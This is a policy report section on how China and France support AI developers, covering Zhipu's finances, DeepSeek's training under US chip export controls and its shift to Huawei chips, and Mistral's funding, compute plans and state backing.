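Bank credit may be a larger form of state help than investment. At the end of 2025 Zhipu had 5.2 billion yuan of unused credit, more than five times the Shanghai investment, and its existing loans required no collateral. State-owned banks dominate Chinese lending, so some of this credit probably comes from them. But a commercial bank might have lent on similar terms because the company was about to list.

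Most of the money goes on staff and computing. Zhipu paid its 1,094 employees 1.36 billion yuan in 2025, including shares. It says its research costs rose partly because it paid higher fees to outside computing suppliers. Its capital expenditure fell by 84%, to 75 million yuan, because it switched from leasing equipment to buying computing as a service. This let it expand without building data centres but exposed it to shortages and price increases at its suppliers. Zhipu reports that demand for computing has exceeded supply since February 2026. In January 2025 the US government put Zhipu on the Entity List, a register of foreign companies that need a licence to receive American technology, and Zhipu has been adapting its models to Chinese chips.

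Paying customers have since become much more important. Revenue from Zhipu's online platform, where customers mostly pay by use, rose more than 27-fold in a year and made up 86.5% of the total in the first half of 2026, according to Huxiu's *营收涨4倍、亏损20亿，智谱还没证明自己* (2026). Programming tasks drove most of the growth. On-premises revenue, where state orders are most likely to appear, fell by a fifth. Zhipu's sales were running at an annual rate of $1.6 billion in August, while Anthropic's had passed $65 billion by the end of July, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper.

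Huxiu, a Chinese business site, doubts that this growth will soon make Zhipu profitable. The company's gross profit rose by about 160 million yuan in the first half, but its research spending rose by about 540 million. However, its loss per yuan of revenue fell to 2.1 yuan, from 9.2 a year earlier.

Stock market investors have covered the gap. Within six months of listing, Zhipu had spent over 93% of the HK$4.9 billion it raised. On 9 July it arranged to sell up to HK$31.4 billion (about $4 billion) of new shares, and planned to spend the proceeds on research, computing, acquisitions and general expenses by the end of 2027. The sale could raise almost 29 times what the two Shanghai investors put in a year earlier. Early state money may have reassured other investors, but a fall in the share price would now slow Zhipu more than losing any one state shareholder.

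### The public institutes

The Beijing Academy of AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory are much closer to the state than Zhipu is. The Beijing academy opened in 2018 with support from the city and the science ministry. In 2021 it presented Wu Dao 2.0, which had 1.75 trillion parameters, more than any other publicly known model at the time. Tang Jie, the Tsinghua professor who led that project, is one of the founders who control Zhipu's largest block of shares. The academy has since put much of its effort into tools for other developers, including software for running models on different makes of chip.

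The state laboratory in Shanghai, founded in 2020, still releases large models under the name Intern. It built Intern-S1, a scientific model from July 2025, by training a language model from Alibaba, a private company, on a further 5 trillion tokens. With 28 billion parameters active for each token, this training took about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, or 600,000 hours on an H100-class chip at 40% utilisation, which is modest by the standards of a frontier lab. Alibaba had used nearly six times as much compute to pretrain the original model, and Grok 4 took about 600 times as much as the laboratory's additional training.

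The five-year plan divides the work in a similar way. National laboratories are to lead major scientific projects, while companies are to play the main role in investing in research and bringing results to market. A public institute can work on evaluation methods, scientific data or chip software without having to sell anything, and private labs benefit from the results. Zhipu, by contrast, has to keep releasing models that developers will pay for.

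### General AI or industrial use

American and European observers disagree about whether Beijing is racing to build general AI, a system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. In the plan, the government commits to "actively exploring pathways towards general AI". The plan lists AI first among frontier technologies, ahead of quantum computing and nuclear fusion, and its section on brain science includes the goal of a brain-inspired general intelligence system. Janes notes that the plan also emphasises AI and autonomous systems in preparing the armed forces for "intelligentised" warfare. State investors have bought into Zhipu, whose management describes it as a laboratory "driven by the faith in AGI" (artificial general intelligence).

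But most of the text concerns the use of AI. The phrase about general AI takes up half a sentence in a passage that also promotes models for particular industries and treats valuable applications as the main driver of better models. In another chapter, the government promises "unconventional measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips, machine tools, scientific instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing, but the list does not include AI models. The government promises only feasibility studies for very large computing clusters, which a race would require.

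Several analysts read the plan this way. Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026), a commentary published three weeks after the plan's release, calls its tone on AI "remarkably subdued", given that Chinese developers had built seven of the 28 top-ranked language models that month. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* also finds that Beijing puts broad deployment ahead of an exclusive focus on the frontier. Arcesati's *China's next five-year bet on AI*, written for the Berlin think tank MERICS before the plan was adopted, describes an "all-in embrace" of AI and expects large bets on robots and humanoids. That is compatible with the other two assessments, because a government can bet heavily on AI without betting mainly on the most capable model.

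The spending figures support the same conclusion. Denain and Wu's rental prices and spending shares imply that all the research computing behind a model trained with 10^27 FLOP would cost about $4 billion to $21 billion. The national AI fund's capital of 60 billion yuan, now worth almost $9 billion, is within that range, but it has to support the whole industry for years. Zhipu's total research budget for the first half of the year was about $310 million.

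These comparisons are limited because published plans would not reveal a classified programme, and officials can measure the spread of devices and agents more easily than progress towards general AI. Wider use also brings in revenue that labs can spend on stronger models, as at Zhipu. The government's caution about large clusters may be due more to a chip shortage than to a lack of ambition, in which case better supply could quickly change its policy. On present evidence, though, the labs are racing, mostly with private money, while the state prioritises industrial use and domestic chip production. This assessment would change if Beijing gave one lab a cluster of several hundred thousand chips or paid directly for a leading training run.

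China's diplomacy fits either interpretation. Presidents Xi and Trump discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that, in China's account of the talks, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. Even if both governments honour the agreement, they can still build more capable AI systems, because it limits what they may let a system decide.

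## DeepSeek under American chip controls

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek, a private lab in Hangzhou, in July 2023, nine months after the first American chip controls took effect. He also runs High-Flyer, an algorithmic hedge fund that had bought about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips before the controls began and funded the lab for its first three years.

### The chip rules since October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring a licence to sell China any chip that exceeded two limits at once, one on computing speed and one on the speed of its links to other chips. This stopped sales of Nvidia's A100 and H100. The same rules restricted the machines that Chinese factories need to make advanced chips. To keep its Chinese customers, Nvidia made the A800 and H800, whose slower links put them under the second limit. DeepSeek used H800s. On 17 October 2023 the department dropped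 the limit on link speed and instead judged chips by their total performance and their performance per unit of area, which ruled out the A800 and H800 too.

Nvidia then designed the H20. Its peak speed is only about 15% of the H100's, which makes it poor for training, but it has more memory and reads from it faster. This makes it good at inference, which means running a finished model, because a model spends much of its time reading from memory when it answers users. In December 2024 the department also restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory that sits beside the processor in leading AI chips and that Chinese firms struggle to make.

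The Trump administration tightened the rules and then loosened them. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China, and the company took a charge of $4.5 billion for stock and orders it could no longer use. In July officials promised to grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China.

By then Beijing was discouraging companies from buying the chip. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain whether anyone could track or disable an H20 remotely. Nvidia denied that anyone could. Officials asked companies to justify buying H20s when Chinese chips were available. In September, according to the Financial Times, the regulator told large technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia had made for China.

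Much the same happened with the far more powerful H200. On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. A Commerce Department rule in January 2026 introduced case-by-case review and capped Chinese sales at half the volume sold in the United States. Within days, Reuters reported that Chinese officials had told customs officers to keep the H200 out. Later that month, Reuters reported that Beijing had approved purchases by several large companies and given DeepSeek conditional approval.

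Purchases therefore needed approval from two governments, and the shortage continued. In an October analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) wrote that DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs".

### The model-access bans

American developers have also cut off Chinese users on their own initiative. OpenAI never listed China among the countries it serves, but many Chinese programmers connected their software to its models anyway. In June 2024 the company warned them that it would block this traffic from 9 July. Microsoft continued to sell business customers in China access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud.

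Anthropic had also excluded users in China, and on 5 September 2025 it extended the ban to any company majority-owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in China or another unsupported region. A Chinese group's subsidiary in Singapore lost access under this rule.

These bans hurt companies that build products on other developers' models more than they hurt DeepSeek, which trains its own. They may even have helped DeepSeek, because Chinese businesses that lost an American supplier needed a domestic one.

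### What DeepSeek-V3 took to train

DeepSeek released V3, the model that made its name abroad, in December 2024. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), its engineers trained it on 2,048 H800s, a chip that Washington had banned from sale to China 14 months earlier. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, and it learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual rule gives its training compute:

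6 × 37 × 10^9 × 14.8 × 10^12 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek reports 2.788 million GPU-hours in total, of which pretraining took 2.664 million. If the chips had run constantly at their peak of 10^15 operations per second, they would have done about 9.6 × 10^24 operations during pretraining. V3's chips therefore achieved about 34% of their peak, near the top of the 15–35% range that Denain and Wu assume for pretraining on the H800. This makes the claimed GPU-hours plausible without a hidden cluster but does not prove them, because outsiders can count the parameters in the published model but must rely on DeepSeek's figure for the number of training tokens.

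The widely quoted $5.6 million cost of V3 is the number of GPU-hours multiplied by an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour. DeepSeek states that this excludes earlier research and trial runs. It also leaves out salaries, data and the training of the R1-series reasoning model that DeepSeek distilled into V3. If the final run made up 9.6–22.6% of research computing, as at the three companies Denain and Wu studied, the full computing bill was about $25 million to $58 million. SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had spent far more on servers, about $1.6 billion.

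V3 still took little compute to train by the standards of its time. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares it with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which performed about as well or worse and took 30.84 million GPU-hours on the better H100 chip, eleven times as many as V3. The figures for both models cover only the training of the released version.

### How the design saved computing

Much of the saving came from V3's mixture-of-experts design. Most of the model's layers contain many small sub-networks called experts. A router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the eight with the highest scores, while a shared expert processes every token. V3 can therefore store what it has learned in 671 billion parameters but use only about one-eighteenth of them for each token.

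The router can easily overuse a few experts and leave the others idle. Developers usually discourage this with a penalty during training, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek gave each expert a bonus that affects only which experts the router chooses. After every training step, the software lowers the bonus of overloaded experts and raises that of underused ones.

DeepSeek spreads experts across many machines, so tokens have to travel between them, and the H800's links are its weak point. DeepSeek found that communication between machines would take about as long as the computing. Its engineers therefore limited each token to four machines and set aside part of every chip to manage the traffic. They also scheduled the work so that data for one batch could travel while the chip was computing another.

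DeepSeek also did most of V3's heavy arithmetic in an 8-bit format called FP8, rather than the 16-bit formats developers commonly used for training. This saves memory and in theory doubles the speed of the arithmetic. But 8 bits cover a narrow range, so one extreme value can force the values scaled with it to round to nearly zero. DeepSeek reduced this problem by scaling values in small groups, with 128 values in each group for the data passing through the network.

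The H800 also adds up FP8 products imprecisely, with errors of up to nearly 2% in an early test. The engineers moved the running total to a more precise format after every 128 terms and kept the most sensitive parts of the network in more precise formats. In tests on two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25% of a 16-bit run's.

### The models of 2026

DeepSeek published a preview of its next major model, V4, in April 2026. Its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes a large version called Pro and a small one called Flash. On 10 September, the company followed with V4.1-Flash, the smallest model of a new design (DeepSeek, 2026). The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 reports in *DeepSeek V4.1重回国产一哥！全新架构非对称Transformer，Engram用上了* that DeepSeek pretrained V4.1-Flash on 45 trillion tokens.

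| Model | Release | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Pretraining compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| V4-Pro | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 |
| V4.1-Flash | September 2026 | 552 billion | 8 billion for input, 16 billion for output | 45 trillion | about 4.3 × 10^24 |

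The compute figures use the same rule as before, and the figure for V4.1-Flash assumes that every training token used 16 billion parameters. V4-Pro took about a fiftieth of the compute of Grok 4. DeepSeek judged that V4-Pro trailed the leading models by three to six months.

DeepSeek reduced memory use in both generations. While a model reads a long document, it stores intermediate results in a KV cache so that it need not recalculate them for every new word. With a million tokens of text, V4-Pro needs a tenth of the cache that its predecessor V3.2 did. V4.1-Flash's cache needs a quarter of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that the previous generation's did. V4.1-Flash also saves computing, because most of a user's prompt passes through only the first 20 of its 40 layers. The United States has controlled HBM exports since December 2024, so a Chinese lab gains more than most from using less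 of it.

In DeepSeek's own tests, V4.1-Flash outperformed V4-Pro overall and leading American models on some software and cybersecurity tasks. It still trailed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on graduate-level science questions, according to 刘 (2026) in *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash转正，模型价格战继续*. Early outside tests suggested good value for money rather than a clear lead, according to Franzen (2026) in the technology site VentureBeat. The Information's *DeepSeek’s Upgraded V4.1-Flash Model Shakes Up AI Industry* reports that an update on 17 October brought the model closer to the frontier.

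The larger V4.1-Pro is taking longer. Since 14 September DeepSeek has answered requests for V4-Pro with V4.1-Flash, which it said it would do until V4.1-Pro launched. *期待已久的大的终于出现了* (2026), a post on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, reported on 8 November that DeepSeek seemed to be testing V4.1-Pro on some users. A software developer had noticed that the service solved 32 of his 50 private test tasks, up from 24 with the August version of V4-Pro. The post relayed hopes of a launch the following week, but DeepSeek had apparently not released the model by early December.

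### Running and training on Huawei chips

The main Chinese alternative to Nvidia is Huawei's Ascend series, including the 910C and the newer 950. Feng (2026) writes in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* that Chinese chips are much better established in inference than in training. For inference, a company can serve users from many small groups of chips, and if one group fails, the others keep working. In a training run, thousands of chips have to exchange data constantly for weeks, so a slow link or a faulty chip can hold up all of them.

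DeepSeek seems to have had trouble training on Huawei's Ascend chips in 2025. The Financial Times reported in August that Chinese officials had encouraged the lab to use them to train R2, the planned successor to its R1 reasoning model. The runs kept failing even with Huawei engineers on site. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training, used Ascend only for inference, and missed a launch planned for May. DeepSeek's list of models still does not include R2.

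Quartz (2026) reports that Huawei worked closely with DeepSeek so that V4 would run on all its Ascend products, but that nobody outside the companies knows how much of the training used Huawei chips rather than Nvidia's. In February 2026 a senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its upcoming model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow China to buy. If that is true, V4 is weaker evidence of what a lab can do within the controls.

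There has been some progress on training since. The Shenzhen government says a Huawei-led team put V4-Pro through further training on 1,000 Ascend 910C chips (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). The team adjusted all the model's parameters, which is a real step, but this is a much smaller job than pretraining.

DeepSeek has made its software easier to run on Huawei's Ascend chips. On 30 September it released Ascend versions of several of its core programming tools. On 1 December it published DeepInfer, the system it uses to serve V4.1-Flash on Huawei chips (TechNode, *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026; Chu, *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*, 2026). Most such systems were written for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and adapting them to Ascend takes months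 of skilled work. Other Chinese companies can now copy DeepSeek's version.

The next test is V5, which DeepSeek plans to train on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to Chinese press reports relayed in TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Training is reportedly planned for 2027 on the Ascend 950 (Li, *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, 2026). Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2028, or even 2027. They point out that the two companies need each other, since Huawei has no leading lab of its own to demonstrate its chips.

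### Who pays for DeepSeek

DeepSeek took no outside money until June 2026. It then raised more than $7 billion, with Liang contributing a controlling share and the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL as the main backers, according to Dina (2026) in *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*. Tencent put in about 10 billion yuan ($1.5 billion). Jiang (2026) reports in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* that Liang repeatedly told investors he was still pursuing artificial general intelligence.

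DeepSeek raised nearly $16 billion in a second round later in 2026, some of it from state-backed institutions, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* reports that company registration records list the state-owned telecom operators China Mobile and China Telecom among the investors. DeepSeek now has state shareholders, as Zhipu does, though it took them on much later in its life than Zhipu did.

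The two rounds come to about $23 billion, slightly more than the highest cost estimate for all the research computing behind a model trained with 10^27 FLOP. DeepSeek could now afford to try to build such a model if it could get the chips.

### The distillation dispute

OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models, which OpenAI's terms forbid when the aim is to build a competitor. It repeated the charge in a memo to Congress in February 2026. Later that month Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In April the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Chinese entities of distilling American models on an industrial scale.

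Distillation is normal practice. DeepSeek built V4 by training separate specialist models in fields such as mathematics and programming, then distilling them into one. The dispute is about whether it also distilled other developers' models without permission.

DeepSeek's researchers wrote in *Nature* in September 2025 that V3's pretraining data came from ordinary web pages and e-books, some of which contained answers generated by OpenAI's models. They said V3 might have learned from these answers indirectly, but that they had not included them on purpose. The Chinese government rejected the American accusations of 2026 as groundless. Other critics of the accusations replied that American labs had themselves trained on copyrighted books and articles without asking.

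Distillation seems to have played a limited role at DeepSeek, judging by Anthropic's own figures. Anthropic attributed about 150,000 of the 16 million exchanges to the lab. Even at 10,000 tokens per exchange, the total would be 1.5 billion tokens, less than a twenty-thousandth of V4-Pro's pretraining data. A small amount of good data can still matter a great deal in the later stages of training. Anthropic said that DeepSeek had asked Claude to spell out its reasoning and to grade answers, and both kinds of output are useful in those stages. Distillation may therefore have saved DeepSeek some experiments and human labour, but it cannot have replaced the main training run.

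Determined users still get around the access bans. In November 2026, TechNode carried a report that ByteDance was tightening its employees' access to Claude and to OpenAI's coding agent Codex, even for those who paid for it themselves.

### Efficiency and delay

Some observers conclude from V3 that the controls backfired by forcing DeepSeek to become efficient. Part of V3's engineering supports this view. DeepSeek restricted the routes between machines and overlapped communication with computing because the October 2022 rules had left the H800 with slow links.

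But mixture-of-experts design and 8-bit arithmetic save money for any developer, and the H100 supports both. Efficiency also makes each chip more useful but does not replace chips. With five times as many, DeepSeek could have used the same methods on a run five times as large. V3 is a poor test of the later rules, since DeepSeek trained it on chips that were legal to buy until late 2023. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* draws the more modest conclusion that hardware controls cannot completely stop a country from building models close to the frontier.

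Liang said in a 2024 interview that money had never been DeepSeek's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". He also estimated that Chinese labs needed about four times as much computing as the best foreign labs to get the same result, with half of that gap coming from weaker model design and training methods and half from less efficient use of data. By that estimate, the controls took chips away from labs that needed more of them than their rivals did. Liang had an interest in seeing the controls lifted, but he gave the interview before V3 made him famous and before there was much debate about whether the controls had worked.

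DeepSeek's later record fits his account. The compute used in its largest known pretraining run grew about threefold in the 16 months between V3 and V4-Pro. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, which amounts to more than eightfold over the same period. DeepSeek also appears to be short of chips for serving users, since it charges twice as much at peak hours to spread demand. However, Chinese officials caused some of the delay by steering DeepSeek towards Ascend chips for R2 and discouraging purchases of Nvidia chips that Washington was willing to allow.

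How long the shortage lasts depends largely on Huawei. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that the company planned to make about 600,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2026. At peak speed, these would match roughly 470,000 H100s, less than a third of the capacity of SpaceXAI's Colossus 2. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek V4.1 Pro或为2万亿参数* (2026) counts a 910C as only half an H100 for training, which would lower the figure to 300,000. A 100-day training run of 10^27 FLOP would need 290,000 H100-class chips, most of a year's planned output, and Huawei has many customers besides DeepSeek. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, estimated in December 2025 that Huawei's 2026 chips would have about 4% of the total computing power of Nvidia's.

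These are forecasts from 2025, and Huawei may do better. According to the 凤凰网 article, Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 960, is expected in 2027, one to three quarters ahead of schedule. The article also cites a report that DeepSeek is training a model with 2 trillion parameters and plans one with 8 trillion. On present evidence, the controls have slowed DeepSeek more than they have helped it, but they have also given it a strong reason to make Huawei's chips work. If DeepSeek successfully trains V5 on the Ascend 950, Washington will have less influence over DeepSeek's next model than it had over V3, and Huawei's production capacity will matter more than how many chips Nvidia is allowed to sell.

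## France's support for Mistral

Mistral is Europe's best-known developer of general-purpose models. Unlike DeepSeek, which has raised plenty of money but cannot buy enough chips, it can order Nvidia's newest chips but has far less money than its rivals. Private investors, many of them foreign, supply most of its capital. The French state owns a minority stake, buys Mistral's products, promotes the company and offers it electricity and land, but did not found it and does not run it.

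### Owners and revenue

Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix founded Mistral in Paris in 2023. All three had studied at elite state schools (École Polytechnique, *Mistral, an AI gem co-founded by two X graduates, doubles its valuation*, 2025) and then worked for Google DeepMind or Meta. No French investor has led any of Mistral's main funding rounds.

| Date | Lead investor | Amount | Valuation after the round |
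|---|---|---:|---:|
| June 2023 | Lightspeed (US) | €105 million | about €240 million |
| December 2023 | Andreessen Horowitz (US) | €385 million | about €1.9 billion |
| June 2024 | General Catalyst (US) | €600 million | €5.8 billion |
| September 2025 | ASML (Netherlands) | €1.7 billion | €11.7 billion |
| September 2026 | Samsung Electronics (South Korea) | €3 billion | over €21 billion |

The rounds add up to about €5.8 billion ($6.7 billion), less than a third of what DeepSeek raised in 2026 alone.

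ASML, which makes the machines that print advanced chips, became Mistral's largest shareholder in 2025 by paying €1.3 billion for about 11% of the company, counting shares that employees and others may still claim. It invested another €400 million in September 2026 to keep its stake at that level, according to Techzine's *ASML maintains stake in Mistral with 400 million*. The 2026 round bought about 14% of Mistral in total, so Samsung cannot have received much more than 12%. Bloomberg estimated in September 2025 that each of the three founders held about 8%, which would give them more than ASML combined.

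The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Mistral's annualised revenue had passed $400 million, up from about $20 million a year earlier. Mensch was aiming for more than €1 billion by the end of the year. By comparison, Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026.

### Data centres sold in advance

In March 2026 Mistral borrowed $830 million (€722 million) to buy 13,800 Nvidia chips (Laurent, 2026, *Mistral réunit 722 millions d’euros*). The chips are GB300s, each about two and a half times as fast as an H100, and are meant for a 44-megawatt site at Bruyères-le-Châtel, south of Paris. If Mistral used all of them for 100 days at 40% of their peak speed, it could train a model with about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly a quarter of Grok 4's training compute. But it also needs chips for experiments and for serving customers.

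Mistral wants up to a gigawatt of capacity across Europe by 2030, more than twenty times the capacity at Bruyères-le-Châtel. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet*, explains how Mistral hopes to pay for this. Customers commit for around five years, with no early exit, to buy "European Compute Units", which they can exchange for computing once the data centres exist. Mistral can show these contracts to lenders, and the buyers bear part of the risk that construction runs late. The first five buyers, announced in August 2026, were ASML, the travel technology company Amadeus, the consultancy Capgemini, the shipping group CMA CGM and Caisse des Dépôts, a French state financial institution.

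These orders are weaker evidence of demand than they look, because ASML is helping to fill data centres that its own investment helps to build, and Caisse des Dépôts belongs to the state that promotes Mistral. Microsoft provided better evidence in July 2026, when it promised to use part of Mistral's European computing capacity in a deal worth several billion dollars, according to La Clé Publique's *Mistral lève 3 milliards pour sa capacité de calcul européenne* (2026). But Mistral cannot train its own models on the chips that serve Microsoft.

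### What the French state provides

The state's direct investment in Mistral goes through Bpifrance, the public investment bank, which has held shares since the first round in 2023 and took part again in 2026. Bpifrance also joined the banks that made the March loan. Neither Bpifrance nor Mistral usually publishes the size of the bank's contributions. Like any company in France, Mistral can claim a tax credit worth 30% of its first €100 million of eligible research spending each year, and 5% of the rest.

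European public money may now matter more. The Scaleup Europe Fund, which co-led the latest round, has roughly €5 billion and was set up by the European Commission, according to *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026). The private equity firm EQT manages the fund. Luxembourg's government also bought shares.

The French state is also a customer. In January 2026 the armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement that lets the services and several related research bodies use Mistral's models on French infrastructure. The agreement sets the terms for orders but does not guarantee their volume. The employment agency France Travail announced a partnership with Mistral in February 2025, and the government's digital directorate has tested an assistant based on Mistral's models with about 10,000 civil servants. At that scale, the assistant can account for only a small part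 of the €1 billion in revenue that Mistral is aiming for.

France also gives Mistral political support, which costs the treasury nothing. In late 2023 France, with Germany and Italy, resisted binding rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act. Mistral, whose advisers included the former digital minister Cédric O, had argued that such rules would hurt European developers. In February 2025 President Emmanuel Macron urged television viewers to download Mistral's chatbot instead of ChatGPT. On 15 November 2026 he called for Europe to have a gigawatt of computing capacity before the end of 2028, with part of it reserved for European companies, and said this would let Mistral "stay in the competition, or even go further". Njeh (2026), in *IA : Macron veut doter l’Europe d’un gigawatt de capacité de calcul*, puts the cost at about €50 billion over five years, to be raised from public and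 private sources. Macron still has to win support for his plans in the EU budget.

France's strongest natural advantage is its electricity supply. Nuclear power stations generate about two-thirds of its electricity, and in 2024 the country exported 89 terawatt-hours more than it imported. A gigawatt data centre running all year would use less than 9 terawatt-hours. In February 2025 the government offered developers 35 sites with faster planning and grid connections. Mistral is a partner in a data centre campus at Fouju, east of Paris, with Bpifrance, Nvidia and the Abu Dhabi investment fund MGX. The partners plan to open the first part in 2028 and eventually expand the campus to 1.4 gigawatts.

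However, Mistral has no special claim to this power. The Japanese group SoftBank plans to spend up to €75 billion on French data centres (Stanciuc, 2026, *France hosts the G7 with an AI pitch*). In July Mistral asked the government to reserve cheap power for European AI companies, arguing that American firms would otherwise buy French electricity cheaply and sell it back as expensive AI services (Chang, 2026, *Mistral AI urges France to reserve cheap power for European AI firms*). SoftBank's money creates French construction jobs and tax receipts sooner than Mistral can, so the government would give up some of these early gains if it agreed to Mistral's request.

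### Why Paris backs a private company

France had tried other approaches before it supported Mistral. In 2012 the state backed two new cloud computing companies, Cloudwatt and Numergy, and planned to invest €75 million in each. Neither found enough customers, and the telecom groups Orange and SFR absorbed them. In 2022 an international team of researchers trained BLOOM, an open-weight model with 176 billion parameters, on the public Jean Zay supercomputer near Paris, with a computing grant worth about €3 million. BLOOM was a scientific success, but it had no company to sell it and pay for a successor.

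Mistral already had a team and American venture capital when it emerged, and the French budget deficit was above 5% of GDP. Backing it gave the government a national developer for a small share of the cost, and a private firm can offer salaries and shares that a public institute cannot. EU law also favours this route. State aid to particular companies needs the European Commission's approval, but an investment by a public bank on the same terms as private shareholders does not legally count as aid. The American order of June 2026 strengthened the case for having a European supplier.

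The state asks for fairly little in return. As a customer, it gets models that run on machines in France under French control, and Bpifrance can profit from its shares. On 9 November, Mistral also signed an international commitment, promoted by Macron, to common testing standards and independent audits before the release of advanced models. None of these arrangements obliges Mistral to train a frontier model or to build only in France, and it is investing €1.2 billion in a data centre in Sweden.

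The French government could block an American takeover of Mistral, because non-European investors need the economy ministry's permission to acquire more than 25% of the voting rights in an unlisted French company working on sensitive technologies, which include AI. This protects Mistral's nationality at no cost to the state, but it also removes some of the richest potential buyers, which may lower the price that investors will pay for shares.

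### Frontier training and customer services

Mistral's largest model with published training details is Mistral Large 3, from December 2025. It has 675 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active for each token, and Mistral trained it on 3,000 Nvidia H200s. The company did not publish how long the training run lasted. If it lasted 100 days at 40% of peak speed, it used about 10^25 FLOP, close to the amount used to train DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

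In September 2026 Mistral's website listed Medium 3.5 and Small 4 as its latest general models, along with one model for reading documents and another for generating speech. Mistral publishes the weights of most of its general models, so it is natural to compare it with other open-weight developers. Even the best of these, Z.ai, was six to seven months behind the top closed models in Epoch AI's October cybersecurity comparison, so Mistral presumably trailed by at least as much on such tasks. It may do better on tasks that such tests do not measure, such as French administrative writing.

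Mistral publishes most of its models, so it has to earn money from the services around them. It sells tools for building AI agents, adapts models to customers' own data, hosts them and rents out computing. FW.MEDIA's *Avec 3 milliards d’euros, MISTRAL change de métier* (2026) even calls this a change of trade. In *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*, its announcement of the September funding round, Mistral says it has more than 125 large companies as customers, including Airbus, ASML and the bank HSBC. It does not break down its revenue by service, but together the services have to cover the cost of training new models.

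Mistral denies that it has given up on the frontier. In its announcement, it says the new money will "significantly expand" its frontier research and pay for more training capacity. But it also treats the race to build the most powerful model as the question of an earlier period, and suggests that customers now want control over data, models and computing. A company that sells control can prosper with a model six months or a year behind, as long as its customers don't urgently need the best one.

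### American chips and foreign capital

A French ministry can run Mistral's models and keep using them, and in those two senses it has sovereign AI. Mistral's ability to build its next model is less secure, because it trains on chips from Nvidia, an American company that is also one of its shareholders. If the United States stopped exports, Mistral could keep using the chips it has already installed but could not add more. Europe could retaliate to some extent, since the factories that make Nvidia's chips need machines from the Dutch company ASML.

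Foreign capital is a milder form of dependence. Boero (2026) asks in *Mistral AI est-elle encore une entreprise française ?* whether a company with American, Asian and Gulf backers is still French. The investors in September included the American firms BlackRock, Andreessen Horowitz, General Catalyst and Salesforce Ventures. They cannot switch off a model, and no single investor is known to hold a controlling stake. But Mistral will need further funding rounds, and if foreign investors lost interest, Bpifrance and the European funds would struggle to replace them. The Scaleup Europe Fund's entire capital would cover fewer than two rounds the size of September's.

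### The pledge of 2 December 2026

Macron and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, chaired a "Tech Creators" summit at the Élysée Palace on 2 December. Eight companies pledged there to work together on AI: Airbus, ASML, BMW, Ericsson, Mistral, Nokia, SAP and Siemens. Seven countries launched a joint research lab at the same event. Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* lists four projects:

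- Mistral and ASML will develop European computing capacity for advanced models.
- BMW, Siemens, Airbus and ASML will create large centres for designing chips for cars, aircraft and robots.
- Airbus and Mistral will use AI in developing low-emission aircraft.
- BMW, Mistral and Siemens will build models for designing and testing vehicles.

Of the four projects, only the computing project would clearly help Mistral train a frontier model. The other three concern industrial uses. None of the four involves Ericsson, Nokia or SAP.

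The French presidency estimates that the companies' projects could add up to €150 billion a year to European GDP by 2030–2035, a little under 1% of the EU's economy (Yehaiten, 2026, *Intelligence artificielle : Macron réunit huit géants européens*). Another 80 or so companies presented about 30 projects worth more than €3 billion, or around €100 million per project.

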